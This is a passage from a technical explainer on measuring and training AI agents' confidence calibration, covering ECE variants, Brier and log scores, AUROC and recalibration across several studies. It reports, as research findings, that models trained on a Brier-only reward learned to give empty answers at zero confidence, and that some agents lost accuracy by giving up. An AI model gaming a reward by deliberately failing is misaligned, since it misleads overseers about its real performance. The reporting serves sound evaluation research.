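Very narrow bins cause a problem too, because they inflate ECE. If every attempt had its own bin, each stated probability would be compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and the ECE of the agent that always states 0.30 would rise from zero to 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Chance variation also pushes ECE upwards when each bin holds a few attempts rather than one.

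The handling of bin edges can also affect the ECE when an agent often reports round numbers. Guo and colleagues put a probability that lies exactly on an edge into the lower bin, while Kängsepp and colleagues put it into the upper one. With ten equal-width bins, an estimate of 0.9 would share a bin with 0.85 under the first convention and with 0.95 under the second. Reports should state the number of bins and the rule for forming them, because others can't reproduce the ECE without both.

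### Equal-count, root-mean-square and smoothed versions

Lane counts 82 major calibration metrics, many of them attempts to fix ECE. The standard version of ECE uses bins of equal width, most often 15, according to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022). If an agent is nearly always confident, almost all of its attempts fall into the top one or two bins, leaving the other bins nearly empty.

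*Equal-count bins* solve this by placing the edges so that each bin holds the same number of attempts. The bins are narrow where the agent makes most of its estimates and wide where it makes few. Nixon and colleagues tested whether this gives steadier conclusions by ranking several recalibration methods with between 10 and 50 bins. When they used equal-count bins, the rankings for different numbers of bins had an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.37 for equal-width bins. A correlation of 1 would mean that the number of bins made no difference, so it still mattered a good deal even with equal-count bins.

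Equal-count bins also create a problem for agents that repeat the same number. Ten such bins would divide the invented agent's 60 attempts at 0.9 among six bins, and the stated probabilities don't determine which attempt goes in which bin. If the software kept the records in file order and the successes came first, two of those six bins would contain only successes, and ECE would be 0.44 instead of 0.40. Keeping attempts with identical probabilities in the same bin avoids this, but the bins are then no longer quite equal in size.

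Roelofs and colleagues suggest choosing the number of equal-count bins automatically, by adding bins as long as the success frequency never falls from one bin to the next. They tested this on ten image-recognition models, after estimating which of three recalibration methods was best for each model. Their version of ECE picked that method for seven models, and the standard version did so for three. However, the procedure assumes that success becomes more frequent as confidence rises. For the backwards reviewer, it would stop at a single bin and give an error of zero. This is a serious drawback for agents, whose estimates sometimes rank attempts no better than chance.

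A *root-mean-square* version squares each bin's distance before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so that large errors count for more. For the invented agent, it gives

√(0.6 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.1²) = √0.184 = 0.43

The difference is small here because most of the attempts have similar errors. It is larger when one group is badly wrong. An agent that is off by 0.10 on every attempt has an ECE of 0.10, and so does one that is perfectly calibrated on 80% of its attempts and off by 0.50 on the rest. Their root-mean-square errors are 0.10 and 0.22, respectively. Roelofs and colleagues prefer the root-mean-square version because extremely poor calibration tends to do more harm. Like ECE, it doesn't count errors that cancel inside a bin.

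*Smoothed* versions of ECE have no bin edges. SmoothECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2023, spreads each attempt's error over the neighbouring part of the probability scale, so opposite errors cancel only to the extent that they overlap. The method also sets how widely to spread the errors, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a number of bins. If the backwards reviewer changed its 0.39 estimates to 0.41, ECE with five equal bins would rise from zero to 0.30, while SmoothECE would rise only from about 0.14 to about 0.15.

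The following table applies these measures to the same 100 outcomes. The equal-count calculation keeps identical probabilities together.

| Measure | Invented agent | Agent that always states 0.30 | Backwards reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence gap | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE, five equal-width bins | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0.40 | 0 | 0.29 |
| ECE, two equal-count bins | 0.40 | 0 | 0.29 |
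| Root-mean-square error, ten equal-width bins | 0.43 | 0 | 0.29 |
| SmoothECE | 0.40 | 0 | 0.14 |

The choice of measure matters a great deal for the reviewer, hardly at all for the invented agent, and not at all for the agent that always states 0.30. That agent is calibrated, so a better measure of calibration won't reveal that its estimates fail to distinguish successes from failures. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) makes a related criticism of SmoothECE's diagrams, which omit *sharpness*, roughly how far the probabilities move from the base rate towards 0 and 1. It proposes showing sharpness alongside calibration.

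### Search agents that became less overconfident

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked the confidence of agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. They ran five models on 646 questions, eight times each, and had the agents give a confidence score at every step. A language model then compared each final answer with the correct one.

Halfway through the attempts, the agents' mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of attempts eventually succeeded, and ECE was 0.46. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65% and ECE to 0.34. Both ECE figures equal mean confidence minus the success rate, to within rounding. This means that the agents were overconfident at more or less every confidence level, and that ECE provides no information here beyond the two averages.

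This may not be overconfidence, though, because the prompt in the main experiments asked how likely the current step was to find relevant information, not how likely the final answer was to be right. An agent can be 77% sure that its next search will find something useful, be correct about that, and still fail the task. Li and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked about the final answer, but they used them to check how well confidence predicts failure and don't report separate ECE figures for them. The 0.46 and 0.34 are best read as the error a user would make by treating these scores as chances of success.

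The agents' scores also became much better at separating successes from failures. Li and colleagues measured a mean AUROC (the chance that a successful attempt has a higher score than a failed one) of no more than 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the end. They attribute the change mainly to agents abandoning one line of search for another, which means that a score given halfway often concerns a line the agent later drops. They detected such switches in 87% of attempts on BrowseComp, one of the three question sets.

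The drop in ECE is not evidence for that improvement. Subtracting 12 percentage points from every halfway score would have lowered ECE by the same amount, provided the agents stayed overconfident throughout. It would not have changed the order of the attempts, so AUROC would have stayed at 0.60 or below.

Something similar happened when Kaddour and colleagues told reviewing agents to look for faults in a patch. ECE fell by about the same amount for two of the models, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT's estimates fell almost equally for good patches (by 0.11) and bad ones (by 0.12), and its AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55. Claude's estimates fell by 0.08 for good patches and 0.16 for bad ones, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. With only 100 tasks, the difference between Claude's two shifts could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09).

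Kaddour and colleagues cut GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01 without asking the agent to review more carefully. They recalibrated the probabilities from its ordinary reviews with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated probabilities to outcomes. Because the curve rises, it keeps the attempts in the same order, so AUROC would still be 0.58. The original estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones, so the curve probably moved nearly all of them close to the base rate of 0.35. The recalibrated reviewer would then be almost the same as an agent that states 0.35 every time.

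## The Brier score and other proper scoring rules

ECE compares averages, so an agent can get a perfect score by repeating its own success rate. The *Brier score* compares each stated probability with the outcome of that attempt. Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed it in 1950 to judge weather forecasts. The evaluator takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), squares it, and averages the squares over all attempts. A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means the agent was certain and wrong every time. Some authors still use Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared errors for both possible outcomes and so doubles these figures.

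For the invented agent, the squared errors are:

| Stated probability | Successes | Failures | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 24 × 0.01 = 0.24 | 36 × 0.81 = 29.16 | 29.40 |
| 0.6 | 4 × 0.16 = 0.64 | 16 × 0.36 = 5.76 | 6.40 |
| 0.2 | 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 | 18 × 0.04 = 0.72 | 2.00 |

The total is 37.80, so the Brier score is 37.80/100 = 0.378. The 36 failures on which the agent stated 0.9 account for 77% of it.

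The evaluator doesn't have to choose bins to compute the Brier score. The backwards reviewer, whose ECE was zero with five bins and 0.29 with ten, has a single Brier score of 0.254.

### Why it pays to state the true probability

Suppose an attempt has a probability *p* of success and the agent states *c*. The squared error will be (1 − *c*)² if the attempt succeeds and *c*² if it fails, so its expected value is

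*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The agent can't change the second term by stating a different number. The first term is zero when *c* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the agent gets the best expected score by stating exactly what it believes. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

The invented agent stated a 0.9 probability of success on 60 attempts, and 40% of them succeeded. Its average squared error on these attempts was (0.9 − 0.4)² + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49. If it had stated 0.4 for each, the error would have been 0.24, the lowest possible when all the attempts get the same number.

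The squaring is essential. If the evaluator averaged the plain distances between probabilities and outcomes, the expected score would be

*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*c* = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)*c*

This is linear in *c*, so the best answer is 0 if success is less likely than failure and 1 if it is more likely. On the same 60 attempts, reporting the true success rate of 0.4 each time would score 0.48, while reporting 0 each time would score 0.40. An agent trained to minimise this score would learn to claim certainty on every attempt.

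The *logarithmic score*, which is −ln *c* when the attempt succeeds and −ln(1 − *c*) when it fails, is also proper. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes. An agent that states 0.99 and fails gets a penalty of 4.6, one that states 0.9999 gets 9.2, and one that states 1 gets an infinite penalty. The invented agent's logarithmic score is 1.09. If it had stated 1 on one of its failures, its average over the 100 attempts would be infinite, while its Brier score would rise only from 0.378 to 0.380.

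An unlimited penalty makes some sense when a confident error could be disastrous. But language models often output "100%" when failure is still possible, so an evaluator who uses the logarithmic score usually has to cap the probabilities first. The choice of cap partly determines the result. If an agent reports 100% and fails, the penalty is 4.6 with a cap of 0.99 and 6.9 with a cap of 0.999.

### Splitting the score into three parts

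An agent can get a poor Brier score because its probabilities are miscalibrated, because they don't separate successes from failures, or because the outcomes are hard to predict. In 1973, another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed how to separate these causes. The evaluator groups the attempts by stated probability, and then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is the average squared distance between each group's stated probability and its success frequency, so despite the name, lower values are better. *Resolution* is the average squared distance between each group's success frequency and the base rate. It is high when the agent's stated probabilities divide the attempts into groups with very different chances of success. *Uncertainty* is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the base rate, and depends only on the outcomes.

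| Part | Calculation for the invented agent | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.6 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.1² | 0.184 |
| Resolution | 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.2² | 0.016 |
| Uncertainty | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.210 |
| Brier score | 0.184 − 0.016 + 0.210 | 0.378 |

An agent that always states 0.30 has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so it scores 0.210. This makes it a natural benchmark. The *skill score* is the proportion by which an agent improves on it:

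skill score = 1 − (Brier score / uncertainty) = 1 − 0.378/0.210 = −0.80

The invented agent's Brier score of 0.378 is 80% higher than the score from estimating the base rate, 0.30, every time. If the evaluator recalibrates the agent's three stated values to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the reliability term falls to zero and the Brier score falls by 0.184, to 0.194. Replacing every estimate with 0.30 would have achieved 0.168 of that drop. The remaining 0.016 comes from the agent's own judgement, and even that figure is slightly too high because the correction is tested on the same outcomes used to make it.

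| | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented agent | 0.184 | 0.016 | 0.378 | −0.80 |
| Invented agent, recalibrated | 0 | 0.016 | 0.194 | 0.08 |
| Always states 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0 |
| Backwards reviewer | 0.084 | 0.040 | 0.254 | −0.21 |
| States 0.99 on successes, 0.98 on failures | 0.672 | 0.210 | 0.672 | −2.20 |

The last agent has the worst Brier score in the table despite its perfect discrimination, because the Brier score compares each estimate directly with the outcome. The backwards reviewer has more resolution than the invented agent, because resolution doesn't depend on whether the higher estimate goes with the group that succeeds more often. Recalibration could make use of that resolution only if it were allowed to reverse the order of the estimates, which Platt scaling normally isn't.

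The Brier score doesn't depend on bins, but its decomposition often does, because the three parts add up exactly to the score only if each group contains a single stated probability. With five wide bins, the backwards reviewer would have a reliability and resolution of zero, and the parts would add up to 0.210 instead of 0.254.

Raw Brier scores are hard to compare across sets of tasks. An agent that always states the base rate scores 0.25 when half of its attempts succeed, but 0.09 when 90% do. The skill score and reweighting the errors by outcome can both make comparison easier, though unequal weights change which stated probability gets the best expected score.

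### When the Brier score and ECE disagree

Suppose an agent states a 0.95 probability of success on half of its attempts, of which 85% succeed, and 0.05 on the other half, of which 15% succeed. It is off by 0.10 in both groups, so its ECE is 0.10. Its Brier score is 0.10² + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1375. A second agent with the same overall success rate of 50% states 0.5 every time. Its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.25.

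The second agent has the better ECE, but the first has the better Brier score. Almost any user would prefer the first, because its numbers, though slightly exaggerated, show which half of the work to check.

### The Brier score as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. *SanSi* (2026), which trains a model to choose among fixed options, points out that with this reward, the expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option.

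ECE doesn't work well as a reward because it scores a set of attempts rather than each one. For a single attempt, ECE is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1). This is the absolute error, which rewards extreme answers. For a large batch, the model could minimise ECE by stating the batch's success rate every time. The Brier score avoids both problems, since it scores each attempt separately and a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

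However, a model rewarded only for its Brier score can learn to fail and predict the failure, because doing so scores very well. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model already trained to answer questions correctly and trained it further with the Brier score as the only reward. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy was zero, but its Brier score and ECE were also zero, which is the best possible value for both.

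Their method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), rewards correct answers as well:

reward = outcome − (stated probability − outcome)²

A correct answer given with 0.9 confidence receives a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one receives −0.81. If the model states its true chance of success *p*, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model always does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

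The logarithmic score doesn't have this guarantee. With it, the expected reward for an honest answer is negative unless *p* is above about 0.65, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets a reward of 0. Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which a model saw up to five random draws and had to predict the next from five options, but could also give an invalid answer. The model trained with the logarithmic version gave the invalid answer almost every time and had 0% accuracy, compared with 34.4% for the Brier version. On a realistic question-answering task, though, the logarithmic version did only slightly worse than the Brier version (59.5% accuracy against 62.1%).

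That task used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. A model trained the ordinary way had 63.0% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.37, far worse than the 0.23 it would have got by stating 63.0% confidence in every answer. RLCR gave 62.1% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.24 it would have got by always stating 62.1%. ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.03, which makes the improvement look more complete than it was. On six other datasets, RLCR's average ECE was still 0.21.

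Most of the improvement in calibration came from the new reward. When Damani and colleagues only prompted the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE fell slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE was still only 0.09 when they told it to skip that analysis.

### Does the calibration reward cost accuracy?

Later studies found that the Brier term can reduce a model's accuracy, although in theory it never gives the model a reason to prefer a worse answer. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. With the RLCR reward, the smallest agent's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, fell from 43.1% to 22.3%.

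Xuan and colleagues point out that, at zero confidence, a correct answer earns no more than a wrong one. The formula *p*² also suggests that a weak agent gains little from trying harder on difficult questions, because raising its chance of success from 5% to 10% adds less than 0.01 to the expected RLCR reward, compared with 0.05 for the ordinary reward.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, give another explanation. If a model's more confident responses are also more often correct, training can lower its average confidence by making those responses rarer, which also lowers accuracy. They prove that accuracy and calibration conflict in this way whenever such a model is overconfident. To avoid this, they reward the reasoning text for correctness and the confidence statement for calibration, so that neither reward affects the other part. On five sets of maths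 problems, this matched the accuracy of ordinary training and beat RLCR by 4.3%.

They compare the stated confidence with both the single outcome and the success rate across a group of responses to the same question. Using the success rate gives a steadier signal. It also largely removes the flaw in absolute error, because the target is then a fraction close to *p* instead of a 0 or 1.

Damani and colleagues had less success with a similar separation. They took a finished model and trained only its analysis and confidence statement. Its accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but its Brier score was worse than RLCR's (0.24 against 0.21). They suspect that a model already trained for correctness is a poor starting point. Ma and colleagues trained both parts together, which may be why their version worked better.

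The loss of accuracy from RLCR varies a lot between models. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) compared ordinary training with RLCR on maths problems and found that RLCR lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points for one model and 7.4 for another. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result of ordinary training first and RLCR second.

| Study | Model and test | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
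| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0%, 62.1% | 0.37, 0.21 | 0.37, 0.03 |
| Xuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Natural Questions | 43.1%, 22.3% | 0.52, 0.09 | 0.53, 0.09 |
| Xuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 61.1%, 65.2% | 0.37, 0.24 | 0.36, 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, maths | 66.6%, 66.0% | 0.31, 0.17 | 0.32, 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, maths | 59.5%, 52.1% | 0.36, 0.29 | 0.35, 0.29 |

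The agent that lost half of its accuracy has the best Brier score in the table and an excellent AUROC of 0.94. An agent that gives up on a question and states zero confidence predicts its own failure perfectly, which improves all these measures of confidence. Reports of an improved Brier score therefore need to include the base rate, especially when the agent was trained on that score.

Xuan and colleagues propose a reward under which even the least confident correct answer gets a higher reward than any wrong one. Training with it raised the small agent's accuracy to 45.5%, slightly above the accuracy from ordinary training. However, the agent's Brier score was 0.303, worse than the 0.248 it would have scored by stating a confidence of 0.455 every time. The reward is proper only if its confidence terms for correct and wrong answers have equal weights.

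Lee and Lee's method asks the model for a second number, its confidence in its reasoning, and penalises a high value when the answer is wrong. For Qwen3-8B on maths, it achieved a Brier score of 0.13, compared with 0.17 for RLCR, with about the same accuracy. For Llama-8B, it recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. Most of this research used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and questions with short answers, so it is unclear how well any of these rewards would work for a large agent that gets one outcome after hours of work.

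### Estimating success from the record of an attempt

A developer can also leave the agent unchanged and train a separate, much simpler model to estimate its chance of success. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) did this in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* with Holistic Trajectory Calibration. This method calculates 48 features from the probabilities that the language model assigned to each piece of text it wrote during an attempt. The features include how confidence changed between steps and how steady it was in the last step. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, then uses the features to estimate the probability of success.

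Across eight benchmarks, this method usually gave much better estimates than asking the agent. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, its Brier score was 0.090, compared with 0.531 for the agent's own statements. However, always stating 0.10 would also score 0.090 if 10% of attempts succeeded. The method's AUROC of 0.644 shows that it was only modestly good at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

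Zhang and colleagues also trained a general version on seven benchmarks and tested it on the eighth, GAIA, which has 165 tasks that require planning and tools. They highlight its ECE of 0.118, the lowest of all the methods, compared with 0.142 for a version trained on GAIA itself. But the GAIA version had the better Brier score (0.233 against 0.245) and AUROC (0.686 against 0.647). Neither Brier score is far from the 0.25 that anyone can get by always stating a probability of 0.5. The general version's low ECE shows that it can be applied to new tasks without being badly miscalibrated, but not that it helps much in deciding which answers to trust.

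In another of their comparisons, the problem showed up in ECE and the Brier score but not in AUROC. A version trained on a different benchmark, MMLU-Pro, ranked attempts at Humanity's Last Exam as well as one trained on the exam's own questions (AUROC 0.645 and 0.644), but its probabilities were far off. Its ECE was 0.504 instead of 0.031, and its Brier score was 0.349 instead of 0.090.

In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) looked for signs of success in a model's internal state, the numbers it computes as it works. One of their methods measures how much this state changes from step to step. The other, the action probe, predicts success from the state at the moments when the agent chooses an action. They compared these methods with Holistic Trajectory Calibration and with a simple baseline, the recalibrated average probability of the agent's text. They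 tested three small coding models on three kinds of task, for nine combinations in all.

AUROC and the Brier score picked the same best method in all nine, and it was always one of the two internal methods. ECE picked a different winner in seven. In four of those it picked the simple baseline, whose AUROC in these cases was between 0.48 and 0.62. The clearest example is DeepSeek-Coder on Python tasks, where 35.6% of attempts succeeded:

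| Method | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average text probability, recalibrated | 0.520 | 0.230 | 0.002 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.645 | 0.218 | 0.038 |
| Changes in internal state | 0.670 | 0.211 | 0.037 |
| Action probe | 0.784 | 0.179 | 0.040 |
| Always stating 0.356 | 0.500 | 0.229 | 0 |

The action probe has the worst ECE of the four methods, and the baseline's ECE is nearly perfect. But the baseline does no better than the constant in the last row.

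The disagreement arises because all four methods were fitted to past outcomes, which removed most of their miscalibration. An error of 0.04 at every confidence level adds only 0.04² = 0.0016 to the Brier score, while the baseline and the action probe differ by 0.051. Nearly all of that difference is resolution, which ECE does not measure. The Brier score would agree with ECE more often in a comparison of agents' raw statements, where reliability errors are much larger.

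The winning methods look less impressive when judged by their skill scores, which range from 0.07 to 0.31 across the nine combinations when calculated from Mammen and colleagues' figures. Even the best of these estimates has more than two thirds of the error of a forecaster who knows only the base rate.

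## How well confidence separates successes from failures

The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a random success has a higher stated probability than a random failure, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a score below 0.5 means that the agent tends to be more confident when it has failed.

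### Counting pairs

The invented set has 30 successes and 70 failures, so there are 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs of one success and one failure. A pair is a win if the success has the higher stated probability and a loss if the failure does.

| Successes | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 at 0.9 | 24 × 34 = 816 | 24 × 36 = 864 | 0 |
| 4 at 0.6 | 4 × 18 = 72 | 4 × 16 = 64 | 4 × 36 = 144 |
| 2 at 0.2 | 0 | 2 × 18 = 36 | 2 × 52 = 104 |
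| All 30 | 888 | 964 | 248 |

AUROC = (888 + 964/2) / 2,100 = 1,370 / 2,100 = 0.65

The 65% figure describes pairs of one success and one failure, and a user with a single finished attempt doesn't have such a pair. It doesn't mean that the agent is right about 65% of its attempts.

The name comes from a graph in which the evaluator plots, for each threshold, the share of successes at or above it against the share of failures at or above it. A threshold of 0.9 gives 80% of successes and 51% of failures. A threshold of 0.6 gives 93% and 74%, the same rates at which the agent writes "done" after successes and failures. Joining these points to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives a curve with an area of 0.65 under it. If the evaluator had only the agent's words and not its probabilities, the curve would have a single point between the corners and an area of 0.60.

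The agent that always states 0.30 ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. The agent that states 0.99 on successes and 0.98 on failures has an AUROC of 1. The backwards reviewer has 125 wins, 850 ties and 1,125 losses, which gives an AUROC of 0.26. Getting the order wrong lowers its AUROC but not its resolution.

### Ties and round numbers

Almost half of the invented agent's pairs are ties, so the rule for counting them matters. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the standard formula, which adds half the probability of a tie to the probability of a win. The formula in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* has no term for ties. Taken literally, it would give the invented agent 888/2,100 = 0.42, which looks worse than guessing. It would also give a score of zero to any agent that always states the same confidence.

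Real models produce many ties because they favour a few round numbers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B for its confidence when sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The model gave only eight different values, and it gave 95% more than half the time. They then replaced each stated number with an average over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. Across four datasets, this increased the number of distinct values per dataset from at most 12 to at least 630, but AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so breaking most of the ties apparently added little information.

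If an agent nearly always gives the same high number, its AUROC depends on the few exceptions. Suppose an agent states 0.5 on 10 of the 70 invented failures and 1.0 on everything else. Those 10 attempts alone raise its AUROC from 0.5 to 0.57. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.68 that came from the 3–13% of answers on which small models stated less than their maximum confidence. Its conclusion that nobody could act on a signal that is identical for 97% of inputs goes a little too far, since a user could still check the other 3%. But the signal can't help the user tell successes from failures among the 97%.

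### Why recalibration leaves AUROC unchanged

AUROC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities, so any correction that keeps them in the same order, without merging different values, leaves AUROC unchanged.

*Platt scaling* is a common correction of this kind. It works on log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *c* are ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)):

corrected log-odds = *a* × (stated log-odds) + *b*

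The evaluator chooses the *a* and *b* that best fit past outcomes, usually by the logarithmic score. For the invented agent, the best values are *a* = 0.51 and *b* = −1.54, which change 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.40, 0.21 and 0.10. On the same outcomes, ECE falls from 0.40 to less than 0.01, while AUROC stays at 0.65. If the stated probabilities contain no information about success, the fitted *a* is close to zero and every corrected probability is close to the base rate. A negative *a* would reverse the order of the probabilities and raise the backwards reviewer's AUROC to 0.74, but evaluators often don't allow negative values.

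Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) measured both effects in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, using 201 customer-service attempts by an agent built on the model Gemma 4 31B. The agent's stated probabilities clustered at 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. Platt scaling greatly improved its logarithmic score, by 5.67, but changed AUROC by only 0.01, probably because they fitted a slightly different curve for each part of the data. The corrected probabilities scored only 0.008 better than stating the base rate every time, so the agent's judgement added almost nothing.

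Researchers often choose AUROC because it ignores the scale of the confidence scores. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it on the grounds that models often misjudge this scale but may still rank their answers sensibly. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that a confidence of 0.9 means a 90% chance of success. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, each model predicted before starting a task which of the task's requirements it would meet, and gave its confidence that the prediction was exactly right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had an excellent AUROC of 0.87 but an ECE of 0.35, which Platt scaling reduced to 0.08.

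### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of when to ask for a confidence estimate. Their 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, where correct solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22. The second copy of each model, which made the estimates, could read the code but not run or change it. Before the work began, it saw only the task and the repository. During the work, it also saw the attempt so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, once with an ordinary prompt and once with the prompt to look for bugs.

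Each cell gives the overconfidence gap first and AUROC second.

| When asked | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +0.35, 0.62 | +0.77, 0.53 | +0.37, 0.64 |
| 25% of steps | +0.32, 0.53 | +0.65, 0.49 | +0.31, 0.62 |
| 50% of steps | +0.28, 0.51 | +0.58, 0.64 | +0.10, 0.52 |
| 75% of steps | +0.12, 0.53 | +0.45, 0.64 | −0.10, 0.52 |
| After, ordinary review | +0.39, 0.58 | +0.55, 0.51 | +0.34, 0.55 |
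| After, looking for bugs | +0.26, 0.55 | +0.40, 0.57 | +0.20, 0.64 |

All but one of the gaps are positive, and most are large. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, so they could hardly differ between easy and hard tasks.

Most of the AUROCs are close to chance (0.5), and 100 tasks are too few to measure them precisely. Kaddour and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for seven of the AUROCs. For estimates made before the work, the intervals are 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude. For ordinary reviews afterwards, they are 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude. Of the seven, only the interval for Claude's search for bugs (0.51 to 0.76) lies entirely above 0.5.

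All three models' confidence estimates had a higher AUROC before the work than in an ordinary review afterwards, by 0.04 for GPT, 0.02 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who sees a plausible patch becomes more confident and pays less attention to how hard the task is. On one task in the web browser qutebrowser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work, because it doubted that anyone could guess the exact name of a setting without looking it up. The reviewer later gave the patch an 82% chance because it looked sensible, but it failed.

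The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the pattern is weak. None of the three differences is statistically significant. If timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would still all point the same way a quarter of the time, and these comparisons aren't fully independent because the models attempted the same tasks.

Other studies don't show a consistent advantage for early estimates. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had ten models estimate their own chances of success throughout 500 coding tasks. Four models, all from OpenAI, had a significantly higher AUROC after finishing than after their first step, while the Claude models tended to get worse as they worked. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, which used newer models, AUROC was higher after the work than before it for five models and lower for three. Its AUROCs ranged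 from 0.69 to 0.87, so discrimination isn't always near chance. However, its agents acted in simulated homes and rated their confidence that a detailed forecast or report was correct, which it could be even if the attempt failed.

With one attempt per task, an agent could get a high AUROC just by recognising hard tasks, so even a clear advantage for early estimates would not show that it can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Only a within-task AUROC, which compares attempts at the same task, can rule out this explanation.

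### Shift and signal

An agent can become less overconfident by lowering all its confidence estimates by about the same amount, which is a *shift*, or by lowering them more for attempts that failed, which adds *signal*. Expected calibration error (ECE) can improve equally in both cases.

In the invented set, the agent could lower its mean stated probability from 0.70 to 0.60 by subtracting 0.10 from every estimate. It could also do so by finding faults in 20 of the 36 failures it had rated 0.9 and lowering those estimates to 0.4.

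| | Mean stated probability | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.378 | 0.65 |
| Every estimate lowered by 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.308 | 0.65 |
| 20 failures lowered from 0.9 to 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.248 | 0.80 |

AUROC can distinguish the two changes, unlike ECE and the overconfidence gap. The Brier score can too, but less clearly because both changes improve it.

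To find out which of these the bug-finding prompt had produced, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much it lowered the estimates for passing and failing patches.

| Model | Drop on successes | Drop on failures | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.42 to 0.30 | 0.58 to 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.66 to 0.53 | 0.51 to 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.37 to 0.24 | 0.55 to 0.64 |

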